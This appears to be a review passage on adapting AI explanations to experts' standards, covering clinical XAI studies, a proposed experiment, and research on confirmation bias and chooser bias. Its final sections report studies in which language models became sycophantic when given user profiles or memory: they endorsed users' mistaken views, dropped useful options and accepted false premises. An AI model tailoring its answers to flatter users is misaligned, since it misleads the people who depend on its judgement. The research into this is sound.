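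*Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) gave a classifier each annotator's identity, age, gender, nationality and education, and trained a language model to write explanations as that annotator would. The predicted labels were scored with macro-F1, which penalises both missed and false labels and gives the three labels equal weight. An earlier system that did not produce explanations scored 70.5 out of 100, and the better of the two new versions scored 93.9. The gain is hard to interpret, because the training prompts for at least one version contained the annotators' true labels, and there were no significance tests. The generated explanations were much less accurate than the labels, scoring only about 53 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to what the annotators had written.

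Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, first tested whether each annotator had a stable way of explaining things. They trained a classifier to recognize the annotator from an answer and its explanation, after removing as much of the texts' content as they could. It picked the right annotator 56.5% of the time from one explanation, compared with 25% by guessing, and 96.4% of the time when they averaged 50 explanations by the same person. The annotators did have personal habits, but one explanation was often not enough to identify who wrote it.

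The researchers then tried to reproduce those habits. They gave a language model 50 of an annotator's past answers and a written profile, or fine-tuned it on all of the annotator's training examples. They also developed cross-annotator preference optimization (CAPO). When two annotators gave the same or nearly the same answer to an item, CAPO trains the model to prefer the target annotator's explanation to the other one. Because the answers hardly differ, the model has to learn how the target annotator justifies a conclusion. CAPO treats the other explanation as less typical of the target annotator, not as wrong.

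The table gives the results for Qwen3, one of the language models tested, on the pairs of texts and on a second task. In the second task, four annotators rated how closely two questions or sentences matched in meaning, on a scale from −5 to 5. A separate language model tested how recognizable each explanation was by comparing it with answers from all four annotators and picking the closest, so guessing would score 25%.

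| Method | Same label as the annotator | Recognized as the annotator | Same rating as the annotator (second task) | Recognized as the annotator (second task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the annotator | 47.2% | 23.7% | 29.2% | 23.7% |
| Profile and 50 examples | 54.5% | 28.2% | 41.5% | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 63.8% | 30.0% | 45.0% | 51.2% |
| CAPO | 62.7% | 32.8% | 45.5% | 56.0% |

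CAPO imitated explanations best, though on the first task the judge still recognized only a third of them. In one example, the first text was "He's a bad lot" and the second was "He's a dishonest person". The annotator had left the question open because bad people can be honest or dishonest. CAPO's explanation kept to that point, while the fine-tuned model's added the irrelevant possibility that he was also a good person.

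These methods adapt both the wording of an explanation and something closer to its standards. They pick up the length of a person's sentences, how often the person hedges, and how the person handles evidence. For example, one person may accept that a text implies another because the two share vocabulary, while someone else objects that the second text adds something new. Chen and colleagues could still identify the human annotators almost perfectly after filtering out measurable features of style, so the annotators' habits were not just stylistic. But the researchers do not claim to have isolated a person's reasoning from their way of writing.

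A hospital would have two further problems. First, few doctors write down their reasons often enough to match the hundreds of explained judgments that Chen and colleagues had from each person. Second, Dr A's past judgments would include mistakes, and a system trained on them would learn those mistakes along with Dr A's standards. When the four annotators later reviewed whether the explanations supported the labels, their agreement rose substantially, so some of their apparent differences in perspective had been errors.

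### Can a system infer an expert's standards?

A system can predict an expert's decisions well without identifying the standards behind them. Suppose two doctors are each 50% confident that an alert is right, and neither acts on it after seeing favorable outcome figures. The first gives the figures a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises her confidence to 75%, but she acts only above 80%. The second gives them a ratio of 1, so he stays at 50%, and he acts above 60%. They made the same decision, but the first wants more evidence of the same kind and the second wants a different kind.

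The system could use a well-chosen case to tell the two doctors apart. If it presented two independent sets of figures, each as strong as the first, one doctor would reach 90% and act, while the other would stay at 50%. The system could also ask the doctors for their probabilities. But if it has already classified a doctor as preferring mechanisms and shows only those, it will never learn how that doctor responds to figures.

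Some evidence suggests that language models can reproduce the standards of a group. Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025), in *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, define a community's epistemic stance as a function that takes an event and a state of uncertainty and returns the probability of each kind of response, such as disputing the report, suggesting another cause, suspending judgment, demanding evidence or deferring to an authority. This resembles Schoenfield's function from evidence to belief, except that it describes how people respond to a report and need not lead them toward the truth.

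One study adapted language models to Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers, and to conservative and liberal Twitter users in the United States, either with a prompt or by training the models on each community's posts. It then suppressed the parts of each model associated with particular events, such as the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, so that the models would not just repeat what the community had said about them. Finally, it gave the models reports with the identifying details removed and compared their responses with the community's own.

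The adapted models disputed, doubted and deferred in proportions close to those of the real communities. Models that had no community, or the opposing one, were much further off, at 0.300 to 0.435 on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the greatest possible difference). The adapted models also answered more consistently when given the same prompt five times.

Gerard and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have removed all knowledge of the events. A short prompt naming the community also worked well, so the models may have relied on what they learned about these groups in their original training. They are unlikely to have learned anything similar about Dr B. The communities were also political and military opponents, so their responses to a report may depend more on loyalty than on standards of evidence. The researchers plan to extend the work to medicine, law and science.

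Fitting explanations to individuals is harder than fitting them to groups, especially for individuals who differ from their colleagues. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms that predict individual people's ratings on 46 datasets of texts rated for qualities such as politeness, emotion and hate speech. They calculated how often others disagreed with each annotator's ratings, then tested whether this was related to the algorithms' errors. They measured error as the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings, divided by the square of the scale's range.

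People who disagreed more with others were harder to predict. An increase of one standard deviation in disagreement was associated with an increase of 0.025 in the error (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033), which would add about 250 to the average squared error on a scale from 0 to 100. The pattern held whichever family of algorithms the researchers left out. They found no significant evidence that the algorithms did worse on people who had supplied fewer ratings.

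Part of the effect may come from carelessness, since a person who rates at random will disagree with others and be impossible to predict. The study does not separate such people from those with unusual but consistent standards, which should in principle be possible to learn. It is also correlational, and because it concerns ratings of texts, it applies to experts' standards only by analogy.

If the pattern does carry over, inference will be least reliable for experts with minority standards, who most need a tailored explanation. An expert who shares the majority's standards will often be satisfied with an explanation written for the majority. On a ward full of doctors like Dr A, a system that learns from everyone's judgments may wrongly infer that Dr B wants a mechanism too. Collecting more of Dr B's ratings might not correct this, so the hospital would probably do better to ask Dr B what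 evidence would change their mind.

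## Do adapted explanations improve experts' judgements?

A system could infer Dr B's standards correctly and still not help, because Dr B might like the explanation without understanding it, or understand it and make the same decision as before. So it matters whether a study measured what experts prefer, what they understand or how well they decide. Most studies vary the form of the explanation, or the recipient's role, knowledge or trust, so they apply to experts with rival standards only by analogy.

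### What experts prefer

Clinicians with similar experience can prefer different explanations. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, to judge predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed. The researchers paired the five who specialized in infectious diseases with the five in emergency medicine by years of experience. For each of ten patients, each clinician saw SHAP scores, a decision tree (a flowchart of tests on the patient's data) and a Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilities linking the inputs to the outcome).

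The infectious disease specialists picked SHAP as the most suitable explanation 72% of the time. The emergency physicians picked SHAP 44% of the time and the tree 36%. One emergency physician, who thought aloud during the survey, liked the tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. This suggests that a specialty's interpretive framework affects which explanations its members want, but with five people in each specialty, one or two could have produced the difference. When paired clinicians rated how understandable and useful each explanation was, no pair reached even moderate agreement on any method.

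Other small studies connect experts' preferences with their daily work. In *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment*, four radiologists favored text, which suits the reports they write, while two neurologists found simplified summaries of patient groups particularly useful. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during surgery, preferred a decision tree to a probability chart or a counterfactual.

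Experts may also like an explanation because it repeats what they already think. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, many cardiovascular professionals said that SHAP explanations matched their clinical experience, and one said that the top-ranked blood marker was the one they would have guessed. Of the 14 intensive care clinicians whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed, 12 linked their trust in a tool to its fit with their own reasoning. Only four mentioned that a plausible explanation might either reinforce or challenge a clinician's view. Six said they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, which helps explain why conflicting explanations of a correct alert bothered them so little. These interviews record what clinicians expect to trust. Fit is an unreliable guide to accuracy, because an explanation will also fit a doctor's reasoning when the doctor and the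 model make the same mistake.

### What experts understand

An explanation can offer the right kind of support and still confuse its reader. In *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, ten participants used a system that estimated the risk of a cancer relapse and showed the earlier patients who had most influenced the estimate. Seven of the ten said the examples confused or misled them, even though a doctor who reasons from similar cases might be expected to welcome such examples. Only three understood how the method worked, and two recalled that the risk percentage had been clear on its own.

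How well people say they understand an explanation depends on how it is presented. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested two attribution methods, SHAP and Occlusion-1, with medical students and members of the public. Participants reported understanding and trusting Occlusion-1 more. But when the researchers took format into account, the only remaining difference was between Occlusion-1 written as text and SHAP drawn as a chart, so participants may have just preferred text. Comparing mechanisms with outcome figures could raise the same problem, because mechanisms are usually explained in prose and outcomes given as numbers.

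Finding an explanation clear does not guarantee a better decision either. A randomized experiment published in 2024 compared 81 members of two neurology societies with 284 members of the general public. Each participant received advice from a decision support system with one of seven kinds of explanation or none. The neurology group found decision trees more explainable than probability scores, but the kind of explanation did not predict how well participants performed. Participants performed worse the more explainable they found the system and the more neurology experience they had.

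### Whether decisions improve

Some experiments measure whether experts follow the advice. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) tested 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions about six invented patients before and after seeing the system's result alone, the result with SHAP scores, or a clinical explanation. They accepted the advice more readily with the clinical explanation than in the other two conditions. This is evidence that explanations in a doctor's own terms are persuasive, but greater acceptance improves decisions only when the advice is right.

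Doctors may also misjudge what persuades them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), AI recommendations changed the doses that doctors prescribed, but adding a simple feature-attribution explanation made no substantial difference. The doctors' ratings of the explanation's usefulness were unrelated to whether it had influenced them. A system that learned from those ratings would therefore have learned little about how explanations affected their decisions.

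Bergomi and colleagues chose their cases so that half of the predictions were wrong, meaning that they differed from what the hospital had done with the patient. The clinicians agreed with the prediction in 86 of 100 judgments. Even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they also accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones (72%). The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show that the explanations caused the clinicians to accept wrong predictions. Some of the wrong predictions may also have concerned borderline patients, for whom either decision was reasonable.

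The largest of these studies, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), did include such a comparison. It consisted of two experiments on diagnosing skin conditions from photographs. In the first, 623 members of the public decided whether each of 12 images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten images and wrong about two. Participants saw its prediction either alone or with a heat map, similar images, or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how much their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

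| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The language model's explanations had the best overall result mainly because the AI was usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 points when it was wrong. An explanation can therefore raise average accuracy while making people worse at spotting the AI's errors. If both effects stayed the same for a less accurate AI, the explanations would lower average accuracy once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time (6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5) ≈ 0.58).

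The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each image, with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Without help, they put the correct diagnosis first 11.5% of the time. The bare prediction raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the language model's explanation by 17.7. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* for MIT News, reported that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. That is true of the averages, but the 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better.

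Incorrect predictions hardly reduced the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their expertise. The lead author told Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a layperson may use the same explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the physicians' accuracy was also too low to fall much. Low accuracy also weakens the paper's measure of deference, which counts people as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance (0.885²) of getting two such images wrong, and so would usually count as deferential. Medical students given the same task counted as deferential more often, but this may be partly because they knew less dermatology.

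The language model's explanations had one clear benefit for physicians, whose confidence tracked their accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with these explanations, compared with 0.08 without any AI. A doctor who can tell when they are likely to be wrong can order a test or ask a specialist, even if their first guess is no better. In the group with language model explanations, the share of physicians who counted as deferential rose by 19 points when they saw the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis.

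In another study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues tested a system whose explanations resemble a dermatologist's own. The 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with predictions and explanations than with predictions alone. Chanda and colleagues found no link between the size of the gain and the dermatologists' experience with dermoscopy, the examination of skin under magnification. An earlier test, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), found significant gains in trust and confidence but not in accuracy.

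These results are compatible with those for primary care physicians, since the experts, tasks and explanations all differed. They suggest that explanations using a specialty's own concepts can help. But all the dermatologists received the same style of explanation, so the study supports using one good style for dermatologists rather than a different one for each. Xu and colleagues conclude that systems should tailor explanations to expertise, but they also assigned explanations at random, so nobody in their experiments received one chosen to suit them.

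### Adapting to trust

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested adaptation directly, with laypeople answering science questions and doctors choosing among four diagnoses. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's prediction and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

Trust strongly affected how participants used the AI's advice. Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of its misdiagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher. To counter both tendencies, the researchers had the system add an explanation supporting its prediction when a participant's trust was below 5, and reasons the prediction might be wrong when trust was above 8.

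Across the doctors' task and two versions of the science task, giving supporting explanations when trust was low reduced wrongful rejections by 13 to 31% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 10 to 19%. Giving counter-explanations when trust was high reduced wrongful acceptance by 10 to 23% and improved accuracy by 8 to 20%. Timing mattered, because doctors' decisions became less accurate when they received a supporting explanation every time. Combining the two kinds of explanation also worked well, and the approach helped laypeople who used a real language model instead of the simulated AI.

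This is the best evidence so far that adapting explanations can improve experts' decisions, but it has several weaknesses. Each condition included only 20 doctors. Explanations can change trust, so the moments of low trust in the adaptive group may have involved different people and problems from those in the comparison group. In a separate test on the science questions, a forced ten-second pause also reduced wrongful acceptance when trust was high, so some of the benefit of counter-explanations may come from slowing people down. A hospital would also struggle to copy the method, because doctors seldom learn the right answer straight away. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the history of each interaction instead of asking people, but none of their methods detected high or low trust reliably.

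Trust is also different from an epistemic standard. If Dr A and Dr B both rated their trust at 3, the system would give them the same supporting explanation, even if Dr A distrusted the AI because it never gives a mechanism and Dr B because nobody had validated it on this ward. The experiment does show that a system can adapt to people without agreeing with them, since the most trusting participants got reasons for doubt.

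### Adapting to roles and traits

If a system writes different explanations for different audiences, readers should be able to tell them apart. In *Mind the Prompt*, Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026) tested this with explanations of work plans for teams of robots and people. A language model wrote 72 explanations, each for an AI expert, an expert in the field such as a finance manager, or a non-expert. Five computer scientists then tried to identify the intended audience. They were right 49.8% of the time for construction-site plans and 62.4% for farm plans, compared with 33% expected by chance. For the farm plans, they recognized 90% of the explanations meant for AI experts but only 23% of those meant for non-experts, perhaps because the technical terms remained. By contrast, the language models that judged XstrAI's narratives matched every one to its audience. The two systems are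 not directly comparable, but a developer who relied on such judges might overestimate how much difference human readers would notice.

Vázquez and colleagues also asked 32 people to rate an explanation, state their preferred level of detail, tone and format, and then rate a new version written to match. For the construction plans, each person gave three ratings of each version. Among the 15 AI experts, 21 ratings rose and 10 fell. Among the 13 non-experts, 16 rose and 13 fell. Among the four experts in finance and management, only 3 rose and 7 fell. Four people are too few to support a conclusion about such experts, and no group received an untailored second explanation for comparison. Most participants said the new version helped them understand the plan better, but reading about the same plan twice could have had that effect. The study did not test participants' decisions.

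Little evidence supports tailoring explanations to personality. In 2024, Nimmo and colleagues found that few personal characteristics were related to how people used, understood or trusted an AI system that gave explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason cite other work in which people's general tendency to trust did not predict their reliance on AI. This is partly why they tracked trust from one problem to the next. In the prescribing study, neither attitudes to AI nor clinical experience was related to how much the recommendations influenced doctors. Xu and colleagues found that deferential physicians scored lower on a critical thinking questionnaire, but their measure of deference partly reflects diagnostic skill.

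These weak results are a good reason not to guess an expert's needs from a personality test. We can learn less from them about epistemic standards, because an open-minded doctor could want either a mechanism or a trial as evidence. To adapt to a doctor's standard, a system would have to measure it directly.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested equally skilled experts with explanations that fit or conflicted with their previously measured standards. A direct test would need experts from one specialty who make similarly accurate decisions without help. Otherwise, a difference in knowledge could be mistaken for a difference in standards, as it could between the laypeople and physicians in the dermatology study.

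The researchers would first have to measure each expert's standards. They could give the expert a series of practice cases and ask for the probability of the event before and after showing either a mechanism or outcome figures. The size of the change would indicate how much weight the expert gives to each kind of support. Repeating the exercise some weeks later would show whether those weights are stable. Experts who give both kinds similar weight, as many doctors may, should stay in the study as a separate group, because a hospital would have to serve them too.

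In the main test, each expert would see new patients and give a probability and a decision before the AI's prediction appeared. The system would then provide one of four explanations, chosen at random for each patient:

| Explanation | What Dr A sees | What Dr B sees |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | Mechanism | Outcome figures |
| Mismatched | Outcome figures | Mechanism |
| Generic | Both | Both |
| None | Prediction only | Prediction only |

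Comparing matched with mismatched explanations would test whether fit matters. To make this comparison fair, the two kinds of support would need the same length and format and, as far as possible, the same evidential strength. Comparing matched with generic explanations would show whether the hospital could simply give everybody both kinds of support. The prediction-only condition is necessary because an explanation that beats another may still be worse than none.

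Some of the predictions would have to be wrong but have true explanations. For example, a patient might really be breathing fast because acid is building up, but recover without getting worse. False explanations would test whether experts can spot false statements, which is a different skill. The researchers would report acceptance of right and wrong predictions separately. Suppose matched explanations made experts 10 percentage points more likely to accept a right prediction and 30 points more likely to accept a wrong one. With a model that is right 80% of the time, the share of correct decisions would rise by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points. With the same effects on experts but a model that is right 70% of the time, it would fall by 2 points.

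The study would also need to check that experts read the explanations. In an online experiment with laypeople, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, 2025) hid an instruction inside an explanation, and 87% of those who saw that explanation missed the instruction. It appeared in an easy case where the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, so people may read more closely when the AI disagrees. Asking experts what the model would predict if one fact about the patient changed would be a better check, and would also measure how well they understand the model.

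Such an experiment would have to be large. If the true difference between the bare prediction and the language model's explanation in the dermatology study were 8 points, a study of the same design would need roughly five times as many physicians to have a good chance of detecting it. Fewer experts would be needed if each one saw all four kinds of explanation, for different patients, because researchers could then compare the same expert's judgements across the four kinds.

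If matched explanations helped experts accept right predictions without making them more likely to accept wrong ones, the hospital would have good evidence for adapting explanations to experts' standards. If the generic explanation did just as well, the hospital could avoid measuring anyone's standards. Mismatched explanations might also be best at helping experts spot wrong predictions, and the hospital would then have a reason to show Dr A the outcome figures and Dr B the mechanism.

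## When does adapting become telling experts what they already believe?

Dr A might accept more predictions with matched explanations only because those explanations agree with what Dr A already thinks about each patient. A system that adapts to Dr A's standards offers mechanisms whether they count for or against the prediction, instead of offering whatever supports Dr A's conclusions. Developers who mean to adapt to users' standards can end up adapting to their conclusions if the system shows only evidence that supports users' views, picks whichever explanation method gives an answer that supports them, learns from users' approval, or infers users' opinions from a profile or past conversations.

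### Evidence that people already agree with

Evidence that fits a person's beliefs can mislead even an ideal Bayesian, as when the system showed Dr B only the recent discharge. Real people also tend to look for, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favor their existing beliefs, which psychologists call confirmation bias. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis from a written case, then saw a recommendation from a mock AI system. They trusted the recommendation more and were more likely to accept it when it matched their own diagnosis.

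Some of that extra trust is reasonable. Suppose a doctor and an AI system each choose correctly between two diagnoses 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 94% of the time. But if the system adjusts its answer to match the doctor's, their agreement is no evidence that the doctor is right, and the doctor's confidence should stay at 80%. An explanation that fits a doctor's reasoning also loses its value as evidence if the system wrote it to fit.

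People judge arguments partly by whether they find the conclusion believable, a tendency called belief bias. If all birds are animals and no animal can fly, it follows that no bird can fly. People call this argument invalid more often than the same argument with cats in place of birds. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) tested whether belief bias distorts studies of AI explanations. They asked 123 online workers to predict which words in a passage a language model would pick as the answer to a question. One model usually picked the right answer. The other picked the first place in the passage where the question's last word appeared. Some participants also saw the ten words that had most influenced the model, according to one of two attribution methods.

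| Explanation | Predicted the good model's answer | Predicted the odd model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 16% |
| Gradients | 79% | 69% |
| Integrated Gradients | 84% | 58% |

Without explanations, participants expected the odd model to give the true answer 48% of the time, even though they saw its actual answer after every question. The explanations largely corrected this, so people can learn from an explanation that contradicts their expectations. But Integrated Gradients performed best only for the model that behaved as people expected. A developer who tested explanations only where the model and the users agreed could therefore choose the wrong method.

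*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2021) found that people shifted the weight they gave to each fact to match the attributions they saw in explanations. They did so unevenly, which the researchers interpret as confirmation bias. Participants in the version published in 2023 included real-estate professionals, who estimated listing prices for German apartments. Misconceptions could persist and even accumulate, and the changes in belief affected decisions in related areas.

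Later studies found mixed effects. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, yet the explanation made them more confident. For each extra point of confidence they had beforehand, their odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation were about 42% lower. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of news classification, explanations raised people's confidence even when the AI disagreed with the reference labels. The explanations often reinforced people's judgments but led some to reconsider.

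*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) tested for confirmation bias by giving some participants two conflicting explanations, so that they could have favored the one they liked. The researchers found no strong evidence that this entrenched participants' views, because most kept their first answer whatever explanation they saw. Spillner and colleagues found that people often ignored the details of an explanation when the AI agreed with them. This is a particular problem for tailoring, because users may look least closely at the explanations that fit them best. Most participants in these studies were not experts, so the results apply to Dr A and Dr B only by analogy.

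### Choosing between explanations that disagree

A system can also confirm a doctor's opinion without hiding any finding, by choosing among explanation methods, which often give different accounts of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One data scientist described a refused loan where the first method showed a past bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and the second showed it weighing against refusal. This person would have trusted the prediction given the first explanation but not the second.

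Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement in several ways. Feature agreement is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) / k

Rank agreement counts only inputs that occupy the same position in both lists. If one method lists breathing rate, lactate and age, and another lists lactate, breathing rate and medication, their feature agreement is 2/3 but their rank agreement is 0. The researchers compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement, more on text than on tables of data. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked regions in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. Two gradient-based methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

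Another 25 people, from universities and companies, then saw pairs of explanations for predictions about whether a defendant would reoffend. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose one and gave a reason. About 33% of the reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, 32% a better match with intuition, and 23% the view that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness.

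Choosing explanations by whether they match an expert's intuition defeats one of their purposes, which is to expose faults in the model. The attribution that scored asthma as protective would have been rejected, and the hospital would have missed the fault in its model. A system with several methods can nearly always find one that matches the expert's expectation. Suppose Dr A expects lactate to top the list, and each of six methods has a 30% chance of putting it there. If the methods were independent, at least one would do so 1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88% of the time. Real methods share some assumptions, so the figure would be lower, but Dr A would still see lactate at the top far more often than with any single method.

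Bove, Laugel and colleagues point out in *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) that LIME and SHAP can both be faithful and still disagree, because they rest on different assumptions. They also warn that an organization could pick whichever explanation suits its aims and use it to justify unfair decisions. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training predictive models so that explanation methods disagree less about them. That would leave less room for choice, although methods that agree can still all be wrong. A simpler safeguard is for the hospital to choose a method in advance, based on tests of faithfulness, and use it for every reader.

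### Learning from approval

Many developers train language models on human preferences. People compare two responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. If they prefer responses that agree with them, the model may become sycophantic, shifting its answers toward what the user believes or wants to hear.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked three preference datasets for this. They used a language model to grade how strongly each response endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim deserved it. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable response minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

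| Dataset | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and in every dataset the two responses were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference was for agreement with valid claims, where the model ought to agree. But voters on Chatbot Arena, an open website for comparing models, clearly favored responses that endorsed invalid moral claims. The annotators for Community Alignment, who came from five countries, slightly preferred responses that did not endorse them. So what a model learns from approval depends on who is judging and what they think their task is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these datasets, so the figures show only what a model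 could learn from them.

Developers can also replace human judges with a language model that follows a rubric. The same researchers chose 20 desirable qualities, such as empathy and supportiveness, that they thought likely to encourage sycophancy, and had a model write rubrics for them. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views". The researchers then trained copies of a small language model on rubrics that emphasized each quality or its opposite. The copies trained to show these qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to show the opposites. The gap was small, but it appeared for all 20 qualities. For 20 qualities chosen at random, the gaps went in both directions.

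A hospital could create the same pressure by rewarding explanations that respect doctors' reasoning. Doctors usually approve or reject an explanation before anyone knows whether the prediction was right, so their approval mostly measures how plausible the explanation seems. It would be safer to wait for the outcome, then reward explanations that helped doctors accept right predictions and reject wrong ones.

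### Inferring what a user thinks

A model that has learned no general habit of agreeing with users can still agree with a particular user if it has information about them. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of real conversations between 38 US students and a chatbot. They then asked five language models about ten personal conflicts from an online forum. Forum members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, so the researchers counted a response as sycophantic if it did not suggest any wrongdoing.

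Without any information about the user, 30% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses were sycophantic. Adding a memory profile, which summarized what the student's conversations had revealed, was associated with an increase of 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1, a newer model, showed no significant change with either the profile or the full conversations, although 41% of its responses were sycophantic without either. Some models also agreed more after synthetic conversations that had nothing to do with the user.

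Jain and colleagues also had the students rate how closely explanations of political topics reflected their views. Giving the model a student's conversations made no significant difference by itself. The explanations moved closer to the student's views only when the model could infer those views accurately. So a system that can infer Dr A's views more accurately may also echo them more closely.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues isolated the effect of a user profile by keeping the user's message fixed. They wrote 3,298 messages for imagined users, each designed to invite unwarranted agreement, and tested 14 models. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the matching user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user had little effect, so the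 increase depended on the profile matching the user.

Memory of the user can also weaken a model's resistance to factual errors. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 questions that contained false statements related to the user's profile. Qwen3-32B scored 92 out of 100 for resisting the errors without memory, but only 52 to 60 with each of four memory systems. After adjusting for length, the researchers found that models gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention (the weight a model puts on each part of its input) as the question.

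*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to epistemic standards, because some of its imagined users preferred one philosophy of science to another. One was a professor who favored scientific realism, roughly the view that successful theories describe the world as it really is. He dismissed epistemological anarchism, the view associated with Paul Feyerabend that science has no universal method. When the professor asked about Feyerabend's influence, Gemini 2.5 Pro called Feyerabend a "philosophical gadfly" and gave a skeptical assessment.

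A language model scored the responses from 0 to 100 for resistance to sycophancy. Adding a profile lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 55.1 to 0.9 and GPT-5.4's from 76.2 to 10.3. GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-5.1, so the encouraging result for GPT-5.1 may not extend to its successors or to other kinds of question. Across all 13 models, the average score fell from 86.9 to 30.9. People still rated the responses slightly more useful, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.9, so a hospital could not detect the problem by asking doctors whether they found the explanations useful.

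The profiles also led models to leave out useful options. When imagined users asked for advice, responses covered an average of 81% of the options that would have been useful to them without a profile, and 44% with one. A profile can therefore lead a system to present evidence selectively even if no developer has told it to.

Models may flatter users partly because they misjudge what users want. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked language models to describe the people behind various questions. For questions about personal conflicts, the most common two-word phrase in the answers was "seeking validation". Yet people expected objective information more often from an AI than from another person asked the same question. A doctor who asks for an explanation of an AI alert may likewise want to know whether the alert is right.

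### Standards and conclusions

A defender of adaptation can reply that none of these systems was adapting to standards. Suppose a system records both Dr A's standards and Dr A's opinion of the patient. If it adapts only to standards, changing the recorded opinion will not change the explanation. Each doctor will get their preferred kind of evidence, both for and against the prediction. Dr A will get the mechanism and also the normal blood pressure, which counts against it. Dr B will get the tool's track record and also the ward's unfavorable figures on fast breathing.

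The reply is sound, but it is hard to put into practice because people often express their standards and conclusions together. One of Wang and colleagues' imagined users loved logical positivism for its rigor and thought ordinary language philosophy lacked empirical grounding. Another loved holism and criticized reductionism for the same reasons. A model could not have worked out which school to favor from those standards alone, but each user's profile included that preference.

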